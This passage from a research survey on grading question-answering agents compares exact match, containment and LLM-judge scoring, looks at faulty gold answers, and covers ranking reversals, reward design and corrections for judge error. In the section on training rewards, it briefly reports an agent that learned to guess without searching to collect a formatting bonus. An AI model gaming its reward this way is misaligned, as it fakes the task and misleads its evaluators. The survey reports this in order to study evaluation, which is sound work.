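| Matches the gold list | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports the answer | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts the answer | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less precise than the gold list, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Only part of the gold answer, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
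| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it wrong | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Several answers without a choice | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

If the judge finds a false statement about the thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. Let *B* be the result and *h* the judge's estimated probability. The final score is

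$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

The small contribution from *h* separates answers with the same path through the form. "Columbus" differs from the gold list, but the note supports it, so *B* is 1 and the final score is 1.00. For another question, about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the gold answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the candidate is "Melbourne". The form classes this as less precise, but the note supports it. If *h* is 0.8, the score is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. The binary judge gave both correct answers 0.

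Notes can also mislead FactForm. One question asks which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength corresponds to a gale, and the gold answer is 8. FactForm gave the candidate answer, 9, a score of 0.98 because the note loosely stated that a gale covers forces 8 and 9. FactForm made the opposite error when it rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps. It read the phrase too literally, while the human label marked the answer as correct.

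### What FactForm gains and costs

FactForm gives more credit to wrong answers than the binary judge does, with a lenient error of 0.073 compared with 0.027. But its strict error is lower than the binary judge's, and that gap is larger. If both graders kept these error rates, FactForm would have the lower total error for any system that is right more than about 28% of the time.

FactForm's advantage comes entirely from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where its balanced error is 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the three simpler LLM judges. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the binary judge has a lower error than FactForm (0.192 versus 0.244). Feng and colleagues accept that it is hard to improve on matching against a complete and current gold list.

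Most of FactForm's improvement over the binary judge came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge, rather than from retrieval. Without the retrieved note, FactForm's balanced error rose only from 0.077 to 0.087, still below the binary judge's 0.112. Giving the binary judge the same note lowered its balanced error to 0.095. Its published error rates imply that it then accepted fewer than 1% of wrong answers, which may suit a researcher who worries more about false acceptances than false rejections.

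The researchers fixed FactForm's prompt, its score table and the criteria for success before drawing the 998 answers, which makes the result more credible. But the result depends on the judge model, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main tests. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that all four LLM graders scored, while the simpler judges had 0.050 or 0.051. Those differences could be due to chance. The 285 answers were also less contested than the rest, because Terra often declined to grade under the simpler prompts, and the methods had performed almost the same on them with DeepSeek as the judge.

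FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, roughly four times as much as a simpler judge. Using it to grade answers to all the HotpotQA development questions would cost about $25.

Multi-hop questions may also be harder for FactForm because it writes all its queries before reading anything. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", it can't first find that he died in Belfast and then search for the currency used there. The comparison included no multi-hop questions, so it doesn't show how often the note would be missing or wrong for them.

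### How many gold answers in multi-hop benchmarks are faulty?

The best evidence on HotpotQA comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several leading models 250 HotpotQA questions with the supporting paragraphs. If any model's answer differed from the gold answer, they inspected the question by hand, then corrected the gold answer if it was wrong and removed the question if it was badly written.

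Six gold answers (2.4%) were corrected and 66 questions (26.4%) were removed, leaving 184. One of the wrong gold answers was for a question about which river a large African bovine can be seen bathing in at the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. HotpotQA's gold answer is "Buffalo", which is the animal, but the correct answer is the Mwabvi river.

The 26.4% is not a rate of wrong gold answers, because most of the problems Vendrow and colleagues found in the reading benchmarks were questions too open-ended for anyone to easily list every valid answer. They also didn't count a gold answer as wrong if it was just one of several names. For a question about a Mexican and American actress, HotpotQA stores "Salma Hayek Pinault", and they added "Salma Hayek". Both percentages are lower bounds, because the procedure misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the gold answer.

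Cleaning the benchmark removed 91% of models' apparent errors on HotpotQA. Few of these were correct answers worded differently from the gold answer, since the researchers had already used GPT-4o to accept equivalent answers. On the 184 remaining questions, four of the 24 models made no errors, 19 made between one and four, and one made more.

Even a low rate of wrong gold answers can cause a large share of a strong agent's apparent errors. Suppose 3% of the gold answers are wrong, and an agent is equally accurate on those questions and the rest, and never reproduces a wrong gold answer. An agent that is right 60% of the time then scores 58.2%, and only about 4% of its answers marked wrong are correct. An agent that is right 97% of the time scores 94.1%, and about half of its answers marked wrong are correct.

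Some faults in gold answers affect only string matching. In an example from *π-CoT* (2025), a HotpotQA gold answer begins "Carolyn Janice Cherry (born September 1, 1942), better known by the pen name". No agent would naturally reply with that whole string, but a judge should easily recognise the writer from it.

There is less evidence for MuSiQue, and most of it concerns the steps leading to the answer. *REALHOP* (2026) contains 790 questions rebuilt from MuSiQue, with invented names as the answers. People who checked 100 of them by hand found two with an error in the chain of facts, both caused by a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing. That rate applies to the rebuilt questions, so it doesn't show how many of MuSiQue's own gold answers are wrong.

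*ConRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the supporting documents mention the entities in each chain of facts, for the 2,066 MuSiQue questions that form a single chain and 6,785 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. At least one link lacked support in 312 of the MuSiQue questions (15%) and 95 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions (1.4%). The check looks for every word of a name, so a link can also fail because the document uses a different form of the name. The final answer was missing from the documents for only six of the MuSiQue questions. That suggests few answers were invented, but an answer can appear in a document and still be wrong.

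*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used an LLM judge to check MuSiQue's steps. When a system had retrieved the paragraph that MuSiQue lists as support for a step, the judge considered the step answerable in 81.7% of 3,275 cases. In the remaining cases, the paragraph may be too ambiguous to support the step on its own, or the judge may have been wrong. A weak supporting paragraph does not lower the score of an agent graded only on its final answer, as long as the gold answer is right.

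Other multi-hop benchmarks can have far more errors. In the audit of benchmarks built on fact databases, only 49.33% of the checked items from the multi-hop benchmark CWQ were correct, compared with 98.7% for FreeBaseQA, whose questions are mostly simple.

### Should the judge obey or overrule the gold answer?

When the gold answer is wrong, a judge that follows it repeats the error for every system. The judge can instead grade by its own knowledge or by evidence from a search, but either can be wrong.

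The case for overruling the gold answers is strongest when the agents are good and the answers are old, because most of the apparent errors may then be mistakes in the benchmark, as in the HotpotQA check. Following outdated gold answers also favours the wrong agents. An agent that searches the web and correctly answers "Columbus" loses a point to one that memorised an old list of gold answers and replies "Cleveland".

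On some benchmarks, however, the gold answer is correct by design even though it contradicts real-world facts. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) examines MemoryAgentBench, which gives a system conflicting statements and requires it to answer from the most recent one. One question asks for the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the gold answer is "basketball player". A judge that consulted Wikipedia would reject it. No outside source could confirm the invented names in *REALHOP* either. Judges should follow the gold answer on such benchmarks unless it breaks the benchmark's own rules, as it does in 50 MemoryAgentBench items where the gold answer is based on a statement that a later one supersedes.

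Errors are also easier to find and fix when the judge follows the gold answer. Anyone can read the gold list, correct "Buffalo" and regrade all the systems. When a judge overrules the gold answer, its errors may vary from answer to answer and with the judge model. FactForm's scores differed by 0.033 on average between DeepSeek and Terra, compared with about 0.02 for two of the simpler judges. The experiment with swapped gold answers suggests that a judge that overrules the gold answer may also favour agents that share its misconceptions.

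For an ordinary factual benchmark, the choice depends mainly on how often each policy fails. Let *w* be the share of answers for which following the gold answer gives the wrong verdict, *r* the share of those that the judge fixes by overruling, and *b* the share of the remaining answers that it spoils by overruling a good gold answer. Overruling gives more correct verdicts if

$$wr > (1-w)b$$

Suppose *r* is 80%. If *w* is 2.4%, the rate of wrong gold answers found in HotpotQA, overruling helps only if it makes fewer than about 2% of the other verdicts wrong. If *w* is 15%, that limit rises to about 14%. The relevant value of *w* for HotpotQA is probably between the two, because an open-ended question leads to a wrong verdict only if the agent gives a valid answer that isn't on the list.

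On the EVOUNA sample, FactForm was usually right to accept answers that didn't match the gold list. People agreed with it on 81% of the answers that the note supported and 95% of those that the judge accepted from its own knowledge. But EVOUNA had marked about half of that sample incorrect, and 30% of the answers it marked incorrect were right. A benchmark with fewer faults would have fewer correct answers missing from its gold list, so a larger share of these acceptances would be mistakes.

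### Repairing the gold answers

Researchers can avoid much of this dilemma by correcting the gold answers and then having the judge grade by them. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) did this for a benchmark whose questions have several answers. The researchers pooled the original gold answers with the tested systems' answers and checked each one by hand against the benchmark's documents, the full Wikipedia pages and the web. They removed debatable answers from both the gold list and the systems' answers before scoring, so giving one didn't affect a system's score. A later system may still find a valid answer that wasn't in the pool.

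Adding gold answers doesn't always make grading more accurate. The AmbigQA benchmark stores several answers to each ambiguous question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that some AmbigQA questions have only one valid answer as worded, and that their other listed answers fit a changed version of the question. The researchers removed those questions, then corrected the rest by hand and added missing interpretations. A judge following instructions to accept any answer on the original list would have accepted wrong answers.

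Removing faulty questions is quicker than repairing them but changes the test. SimpleQA became easier after Haas and colleagues removed wrongly labelled and ambiguous questions. To restore some of the difficulty, they discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which reduced the set from 1,073 to 1,000. They also corrected gold dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. Scores on the new set are therefore not comparable with scores on the original, even with the same grading prompt.

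Checking every gold answer by hand takes a lot of work, but people can start where graders disagree. FactForm and the simpler judges disagreed on 167 of the 998 answers, about a sixth of the sample. These answers are also harder for people to grade. The two annotators' agreement had a kappa of only 0.50 on them, compared with 0.85 on the randomly chosen ones.

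## How much do agents' scores and rankings depend on the grader?

An agent can lead its rivals under exact match (EM) but trail them when an LLM judge grades the same answers. In an early example, *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of getting GPT-3.5 to answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Direct prompting gives the model only the question. Chain-of-thought prompting tells it to think step by step before answering. ReAct is an agent that searches, reads the result and then decides what to do next. ReWOO, the paper's own agent, plans all its searches at the start and answers once the results are in, using about a fifth as many tokens as ReAct.

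| Method | EM | F1 | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 28.0 | 36.2 | 37.8 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 22.4 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| ReAct | 32.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| ReWOO | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.4 |

ReAct has the highest exact match (EM) score, but ReWOO has the highest judge accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting ranks last by EM and second by judge accuracy. Xu and colleagues report a 4% accuracy improvement on HotpotQA, which matches the relative increase in judge accuracy from ReAct to ReWOO. By EM, ReWOO is nearly 6% worse than ReAct.

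Neither gap between the two agents is large enough to mean much. If two systems have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions, and their results are independent, the difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the gap between the two agents is about 2.1 percentage points for EM and 2.2 for the judge, so the gaps of 1.8 and 1.6 points are both smaller than one standard error. The agents answered the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise, because only questions that exactly one agent gets right affect the gap. With *d* such questions out of *n*, the standard error is about √*d*/*n*. The EM gap would reach two standard errors only if *d* were at most 81 of the 1,000 questions, which is unlikely for two agents that search in different ways and are right only about a third of the time.

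Chain-of-thought prompting trails ReAct by 9.8 points under EM, about five standard errors, but leads it by 0.8 points under the judge.

Both graders rank the four methods in the same order on TriviaQA. ReWOO leads ReAct by 4.4 points under exact match and by 7.2 under the language-model judge.

### A trained search agent and its rivals

Chen and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of ReSearch, a multi-hop agent they trained, is a better test because it used the full development sets. They scored ReSearch and four untrained methods with both EM and a gpt-4o-mini judge. One of the untrained methods doesn't search, and another searches once. Iter-RetGen alternates between searching and drafting an answer, and IRCoT searches between steps of its written reasoning. Each cell below gives EM followed by judge accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters.

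| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.2 → 30.6 | 25.8 → 27.9 | 3.8 → 10.4 | 10.4 → 22.4 |
| One search | 31.9 → 49.6 | 25.8 → 29.5 | 6.2 → 12.8 | 20.8 → 32.0 |
| Iter-RetGen | 34.4 → 52.2 | 27.9 → 31.9 | 8.7 → 16.1 | 21.6 → 35.2 |
| IRCoT | 30.3 → 52.1 | 21.6 → 30.7 | 7.0 → 14.2 | 24.8 → 36.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 → 63.6 | 47.6 → 54.2 | 22.3 → 33.4 | 42.4 → 54.4 |

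ReSearch ranks first on every benchmark under both graders, but the order of the other methods changes. On HotpotQA, a single search scores 1.6 points higher than IRCoT under EM and 2.5 points lower under the judge. With 7,405 questions, these gaps are about two and three standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation than it was for ReWOO and ReAct. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT rises from last place under EM to third under the judge.

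The choice of grader matters even more for IRCoT with a 32-billion-parameter model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its EM is 13.5%, about half the 27.2% of the same model without search, but their judge accuracies are practically equal, at 29.5% and 29.7%. The grader also changes the apparent effect of model size. On HotpotQA, moving from the 7B to the 32B model lowers IRCoT's EM from 30.3% to 28.4% but raises its judge accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4%. The larger model probably puts more text around its answers, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

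These results are also some evidence that ReSearch's lead under EM does not come mainly from matching the gold answers' wording, which its token F1 reward favours. If it did, the lead should shrink under the judge. We can compare the agent trained from the instruction-tuned model with the best untrained method on each benchmark, at both model sizes. Its lead grew under the judge in six of the eight comparisons, stayed the same in one, and shrank in one, on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions.

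But comparing ReSearch only with IRCoT gives a different impression. For the 32B models on 2WikiMultiHopQA, ReSearch leads IRCoT by 31.4 points under EM and 20.8 under the judge, so its lead is about a third smaller under the judge.

### Why the gap differs between benchmarks

The 7B ReSearch agent scores higher with the judge than with EM, by 20.1 points on HotpotQA, 12.0 on Bamboogle, 11.1 on MuSiQue and 6.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gap varies partly because EM has more correct answers to reject when the agent gets more questions right. Assuming the judge accepted every exact match, EM rejected 32% of the judge-approved answers on HotpotQA, 33% on MuSiQue, 22% on Bamboogle and 12% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. By this measure, MuSiQue is affected about as much as HotpotQA, and 2WikiMultiHopQA is affected least.

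Chen and colleagues don't break their scores down by type of answer, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that 31.2% of the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are yes or no, and such answers vary little in wording. Xu and colleagues' results on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes/no questions, fit this explanation, since each of the four methods got the same score from EM as from the GPT-4 judge.

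Yes/no answers could account for roughly half of the difference between the 12% rejection rate and HotpotQA's 32%. If ReSearch gets three quarters of the yes/no questions right and always replies with the bare word, these answers would contribute about 23 of its 54 points of judge accuracy, and EM would accept them all. The 6.6 points that EM rejects would then come from the other 31 points, a rejection rate of about 21%.

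Comparison questions may account for some of the rest. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and comparisons make up 48% of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 19% of those from HotpotQA. The answer to a comparison is often a name that already appears in the question, so an agent can copy it exactly.

MuSiQue stores aliases for its gold answers and HotpotQA doesn't, so EM should reject a smaller share of correct answers on MuSiQue, but the two shares are almost equal. The scoring script may have ignored the aliases, or the aliases may not cover the agent's wordings. The second explanation is plausible because much longer answer lists raised EM only modestly in Si and colleagues' experiments.

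Some of the gap could also come from the judge accepting wrong answers, especially from weak systems. The 7B model without search scores 10.4% on MuSiQue with the judge. If the judge accepted 3% of the model's wrong answers, that alone would add almost 3 points to its score.

### Containment and judges in two 2026 comparisons

Recent papers on search systems often report containment match instead of EM alongside the judge's scores. Wei and colleagues tested 19 methods this way on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Their own agent, ExecutionRAG, keeps a checklist of the sub-questions it still has to answer. A competing agent, A-RAG, uses the same model and search tools but has no checklist.

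Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, used containment and a GPT-4o-mini judge to compare 16 methods on the same three benchmarks. Agents-K1 turns documents into a graph of facts that an agent can search. Many of the other methods in both studies also organise documents into graphs or trees.

Here are the results of some of these methods on 2WikiMultiHopQA. "Plain retrieval" gives the model the five best-matching passages.

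| Method | Containment, ExecutionRAG study | Judge, ExecutionRAG study | Containment, Agents-K1 study | Judge, Agents-K1 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 46.6 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 43.0 |
| G-retriever | 47.8 | 25.7 | 46.6 | 27.1 |
| LightRAG | 54.4 | 38.0 | 55.2 | 39.0 |
| RAPTOR | 60.6 | 43.9 | 50.1 | 42.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 62.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 55.0 |
| The study's own system | 73.0 | 74.3 | 67.1 | 64.8 |

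In both studies, LightRAG scores higher than plain retrieval under containment and lower under the judge. In the ExecutionRAG study, it leads by 7.8 points under containment and trails by 7.3 under the judge, and each gap is more than three standard errors. A researcher who used only one of these graders would conclude that LightRAG's graph helps or hurts on this benchmark depending on which one they used.

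Wei and colleagues compare 19 methods, which make 171 pairs. Containment and the judge rank 12 of these pairs in opposite orders on HotpotQA, 21 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue. Of the 21 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 17 pair a simple retrieval method with a more elaborate one, and the judge ranks the simple one higher in all 17.

Replacing EM with a judge usually raises scores, but replacing containment with a judge lowers most scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Comparison questions may be one reason. Suppose a question asks whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first, and a system replies "Albert Einstein was born before Abraham Lincoln." The reply is wrong, but it passes containment because it includes the gold answer, as would any reply that mentions both men. This favours systems that write full sentences, as does containment's trouble with yes/no questions.

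The results by question type only partly support this explanation. When ExecutionRAG used a different model to find passages, it scored 88.1% by containment and 75.7% by the judge on comparisons that first require looking up another fact, such as a film's director. On the simpler comparisons, the judge's score was higher, at 90.2% against 82.8% by containment.

Neither study includes human grades, so we can't tell from the scores which ranking is right. The judge's ranking is more likely to be right, because LLM judges agreed with people more closely than containment did in Verga and colleagues' tests on agents' answers. The judge could still have wrongly rejected some answers, especially long ones.

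Two graders can give similar overall scores while disagreeing on many individual answers. On MuSiQue, A-RAG scored 42.0% under containment and 44.9% under the judge. Wei and colleagues found 81 answers that contained the gold string but failed the judge. The judge must therefore have accepted another 110 that did not contain it, so the two graders disagreed on 191 of 1,000 answers. Wei and colleagues classify all 81 as judge errors, which assumes that containment is right whenever the two conflict. Some of these answers may have mentioned the gold answer but given a different final answer.

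The grader also changes how impressive a new system looks:

| Benchmark | Agents-K1's lead, containment | Agents-K1's lead, judge |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| MuSiQue | 0.1 | 1.2 |

These are leads over the next-best method under each grader. Agents-K1 ranks first throughout, but with 1,000 questions per benchmark, only the 4.9-point lead would exceed two standard errors. Cao and colleagues think the judge results are better because their graph captures the real relationships between entities, but clearer or shorter answers could have the same effect.

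ExecutionRAG's best result shows a similar contrast. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its lead over LAG, the best method other than the two matched agents, is 1.1 points under containment and 10.3 under the judge. On HotpotQA, it drops to second under containment, 0.3 points behind A-RAG. Wei and colleagues use containment to check that the judge isn't just giving longer answers higher scores. But longer answers also have more chances to contain the gold string, so agreement between the two graders doesn't rule out an effect of length.

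### How answer format moves the gap

The graders treat extra words so differently that a researcher can change the gap between their scores without making the agent any better at finding facts.

The gap between a judge's score and exact match (EM) may depend on how many worked examples the prompt contains. In Xu and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, the prompts for ReAct and ReWOO had six examples, while the chain-of-thought prompt had only one. The judge's score was 19.2 points above EM for chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 8.6 for ReAct and 12.0 for ReWOO. Extra examples can help a model copy the expected answer format, which may explain the smaller gaps, but the methods also differ in other ways.

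Jayadas and colleagues raised a small model's EM 6.6-fold, before any training, by replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one. Choosing the best of 12 further versions raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. The better prompts may have improved the model's searching as well as the formatting of its answers, but the two effects can't be separated without a judge or human grades.

Extracting the final answer from a marked place also narrows the gap. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this even with an LLM judge, giving it only the text between the answer tags. This prevents the judge from giving credit for a name that the agent considered and then rejected.

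Getting an agent to put its answer in the marked place may add few correct answers. In one pair of training runs by Jayadas and colleagues, a small reward for following the format raised the share of valid final answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but the exact-match score rose by only 0.9 points.

Training on token F1 should narrow the gap too. Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch only on MuSiQue's training questions, and their results suggest that the gap narrows mainly on that benchmark. On MuSiQue's development questions, EM rejects 33% of the 7B agent's answers that the judge accepts, compared with 46% to 64% for the four untrained methods. On HotpotQA, it rejects 32% for the agent and 34% to 42% for the untrained methods.

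This comparison is imperfect because ReSearch also boxes its answers and the judge's false acceptances inflate the figures for weak systems. Still, it suggests that an agent can learn one benchmark's way of phrasing answers without learning another's. Even with boxed answers and F1 training, almost a third of the ReSearch answers that the judge accepts on HotpotQA fail EM.

### Graders as training rewards

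When a grader supplies the reward, its errors influence what the agent learns. Jayadas and colleagues studied this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts each question several times and learns from how the attempts compare. If attempt *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

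where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from the question.

Suppose the only gold answer is "pound sterling" and five attempts produce "pound", "sterling", "British pounds", "euro" and "US dollar". An exact-match reward gives all five 0, so the model gets no training signal. A token F1 reward gives "pound" and "sterling" 0.67 each and the others 0. The advantages are about +1.2 for the first two answers and −0.8 for the other three. This gives the model a useful signal, but it also teaches the model to avoid "British pounds" as strongly as "euro".

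Jayadas and colleagues trained the model on MuSiQue three times with each of three rewards: EM, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any attempt in the right format. They measured average EM on seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. The untrained model scored 9.2%. These are the best results from the first 180 training steps, in percent.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
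| F1 with a minimum for format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| EM | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

The EM reward came last in all three runs. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of a given one coming last all three times would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. The EM reward also came last under F1 and containment.

Most of the deficit seems to come from unfinished attempts. On the four multi-hop benchmarks, the model trained with EM failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. All three models did best with two searches, and among finished attempts with that many, the EM-trained model was slightly more accurate than the other two. Jayadas and colleagues didn't use a judge, but one would probably also have ranked the EM reward last, because an unfinished attempt fails under any grader.

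The result may not hold for longer training or larger models. One EM run recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% when training continued to about 310 steps, though the F1 run reached 35.2% over the same period. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment on models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain F1 did worse than EM because the agent stopped giving final answers. They also chose the best point in each run with the same questions they used for the final score, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

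Zhao and colleagues used string matching to reward partial progress toward an answer, rather than answers that partly match. Their synthetic training questions come with a list of the entities needed to reach the answer, and a wrong attempt earns some credit if its reasoning mentions those entities by name. When a 7B agent searched a local copy of Wikipedia, the extra credit raised its judge-graded accuracy on HotpotQA from 65.1% to 69.0%, a gain of about two standard errors on 1,000 questions. When the agent searched the live web, its accuracy was 73.8% without the extra credit and 73.7% with it.

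An LLM judge can also supply the reward in training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a search agent trained on scores between 0 and 1 from Qwen3-32B. Agents trained with judge-based rewards can learn to collect reward without doing the task. This agent guessed without searching to earn a bonus for putting an answer in a box.

The judge also sometimes gave the same answer different scores, and GRPO can magnify the difference because it divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts score 0 and the other gets 0.1 only because the judge was inconsistent, that attempt has an advantage of 3.75, the same as if it had scored 1. Chang and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In a paired test, the pass rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with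 it. For the final evaluation, they used a different and stronger judge, which reduces the risk of rewarding habits that suit only the training judge.

### Comparing scores from different papers

EM and F1 were still the norm in the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed in 2024, but more recent agent papers vary in how they grade answers. SimpleQA and BrowseComp come with prompts for an LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues used only Qwen 2.5 72B to grade all 11 of their benchmarks, including BrowseComp and the four multi-hop benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used.

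Other researchers still use only string metrics. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports EM and F1 for an agent called SDP, which checks each step of its plan against what it has found. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, SDP scores 58.3% on EM and 67.2 on F1, while PRISM, the strongest rival by EM, scores 54.2% and 67.0. SDP therefore leads by 4.1 points on EM but by only 0.2 on F1. On MuSiQue, it leads PRISM by about 10 points on both metrics.

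SDP's score of 58.3% can't be compared directly with the 69.0% that Zhao and colleagues report for their agent on HotpotQA, because the first figure is EM and the second is judge accuracy. Across the systems that Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, judge accuracy was 9 to 27 points above EM. If SDP's gap were in that range, its judge accuracy would be between 67% and 85%, so it could be slightly worse than the other agent or much better.

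As with a change of judge, no fixed adjustment converts one score into the other. The two agents also used different models, search tools and versions of Wikipedia, so even using the same grader for both would not show which design is better.

Scores with the same name can also differ greatly between papers. IRCoT's EM on HotpotQA is 49.3% in Jeong and colleagues' table and 30.3% in Chen and colleagues' 7B results, because the first figure comes from GPT-3 and a different search setup. In the two 2026 containment studies, GPT-4o-mini without search scored 30.4% and 38.9% on HotpotQA under containment, and 34.2% and 40.2% under the judge. Different questions, prompts or model versions could explain the differences between the studies.

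Copying scores from earlier papers puts these differences in one table. Jeong and colleagues took their comparison figures from published work. On HotpotQA, F1 is 9 to 13 points above EM for SDP, PRISM and IRCoT, but at most 1.3 points above for the other four methods. Such a sharp split suggests that the scores did not all come from the same procedure.

Zhao and colleagues also copied the scores of several rival agents from earlier research. Comparisons with those scores depend on the earlier researchers having used an equivalent judge, prompt and set of questions. Comparisons among Zhao and colleagues' own agents are more reliable because the same judge graded every answer.

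## How can judge error be corrected and reported?

If people grade a sample of an agent's answers, a researcher can measure how often the judge errs and correct the judge's score for the rest. The basic correction needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. But estimating these well can take hundreds of human grades, and applying the judge's error rates on one agent's answers to another agent can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected.

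### From the judge's score to true accuracy

Let θ be an agent's true accuracy, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones. Its expected score for the agent is therefore

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Suppose Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.97, roughly the rates of the binary judge that Feng and colleagues tested against the facts. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the judge reports 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 49.2%. The same judge would be off by different amounts for other agents:

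| True accuracy (%) | Judge accuracy (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | +0.7 |
| 30 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| 60 | 49.2 | −10.8 |
| 90 | 72.3 | −17.7 |

The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy θ equals (1 − Sp)/((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)), which is 13% for this judge. The judge overrates agents below that accuracy and underrates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a more lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. That judge overrates every system whose true accuracy is below 75%.

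Lee and colleagues recommend solving the equation for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.492 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.462/0.77 = 60%, the true accuracy.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's *J*, which is the same as *P*c in Thakur and colleagues' model of judge errors. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. If *J* is 0, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined. Between these values, the measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by *J*, provided that the judge has the same error rates for both. With a *J* of 0.77, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.7 points.

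Dividing by *J* undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the numerator. With a *J* of 0.2, a one-point error in the judge's score becomes a five-point error in the corrected accuracy.

### Why comparing agents is harder

Suppose two agents each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for agent A, which answers briefly, but 0.85 for agent B, which writes longer replies.

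| | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Judge accuracy | 59.0 | 53.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both | 60.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 |

The judge's errors create a six-point gap between equally good agents. Testing the agents on more questions only makes this false result look more certain. On HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, the gap would be more than seven standard errors.

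A judge's sensitivity can realistically differ by ten points between the systems it grades. In Yu and colleagues' audit of LoCoMo, the judge rejected about 20% of the correct answers from two memory systems but about 6% of those from another.

High overall agreement with people doesn't rule out such a gap. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people on a share *r* of answers can overestimate or underestimate an agent's accuracy by up to 1 − *r*. With 95% agreement, it could underrate one agent by five points and overrate another by five, so agreement alone guarantees the correct order only for agents more than ten points apart.

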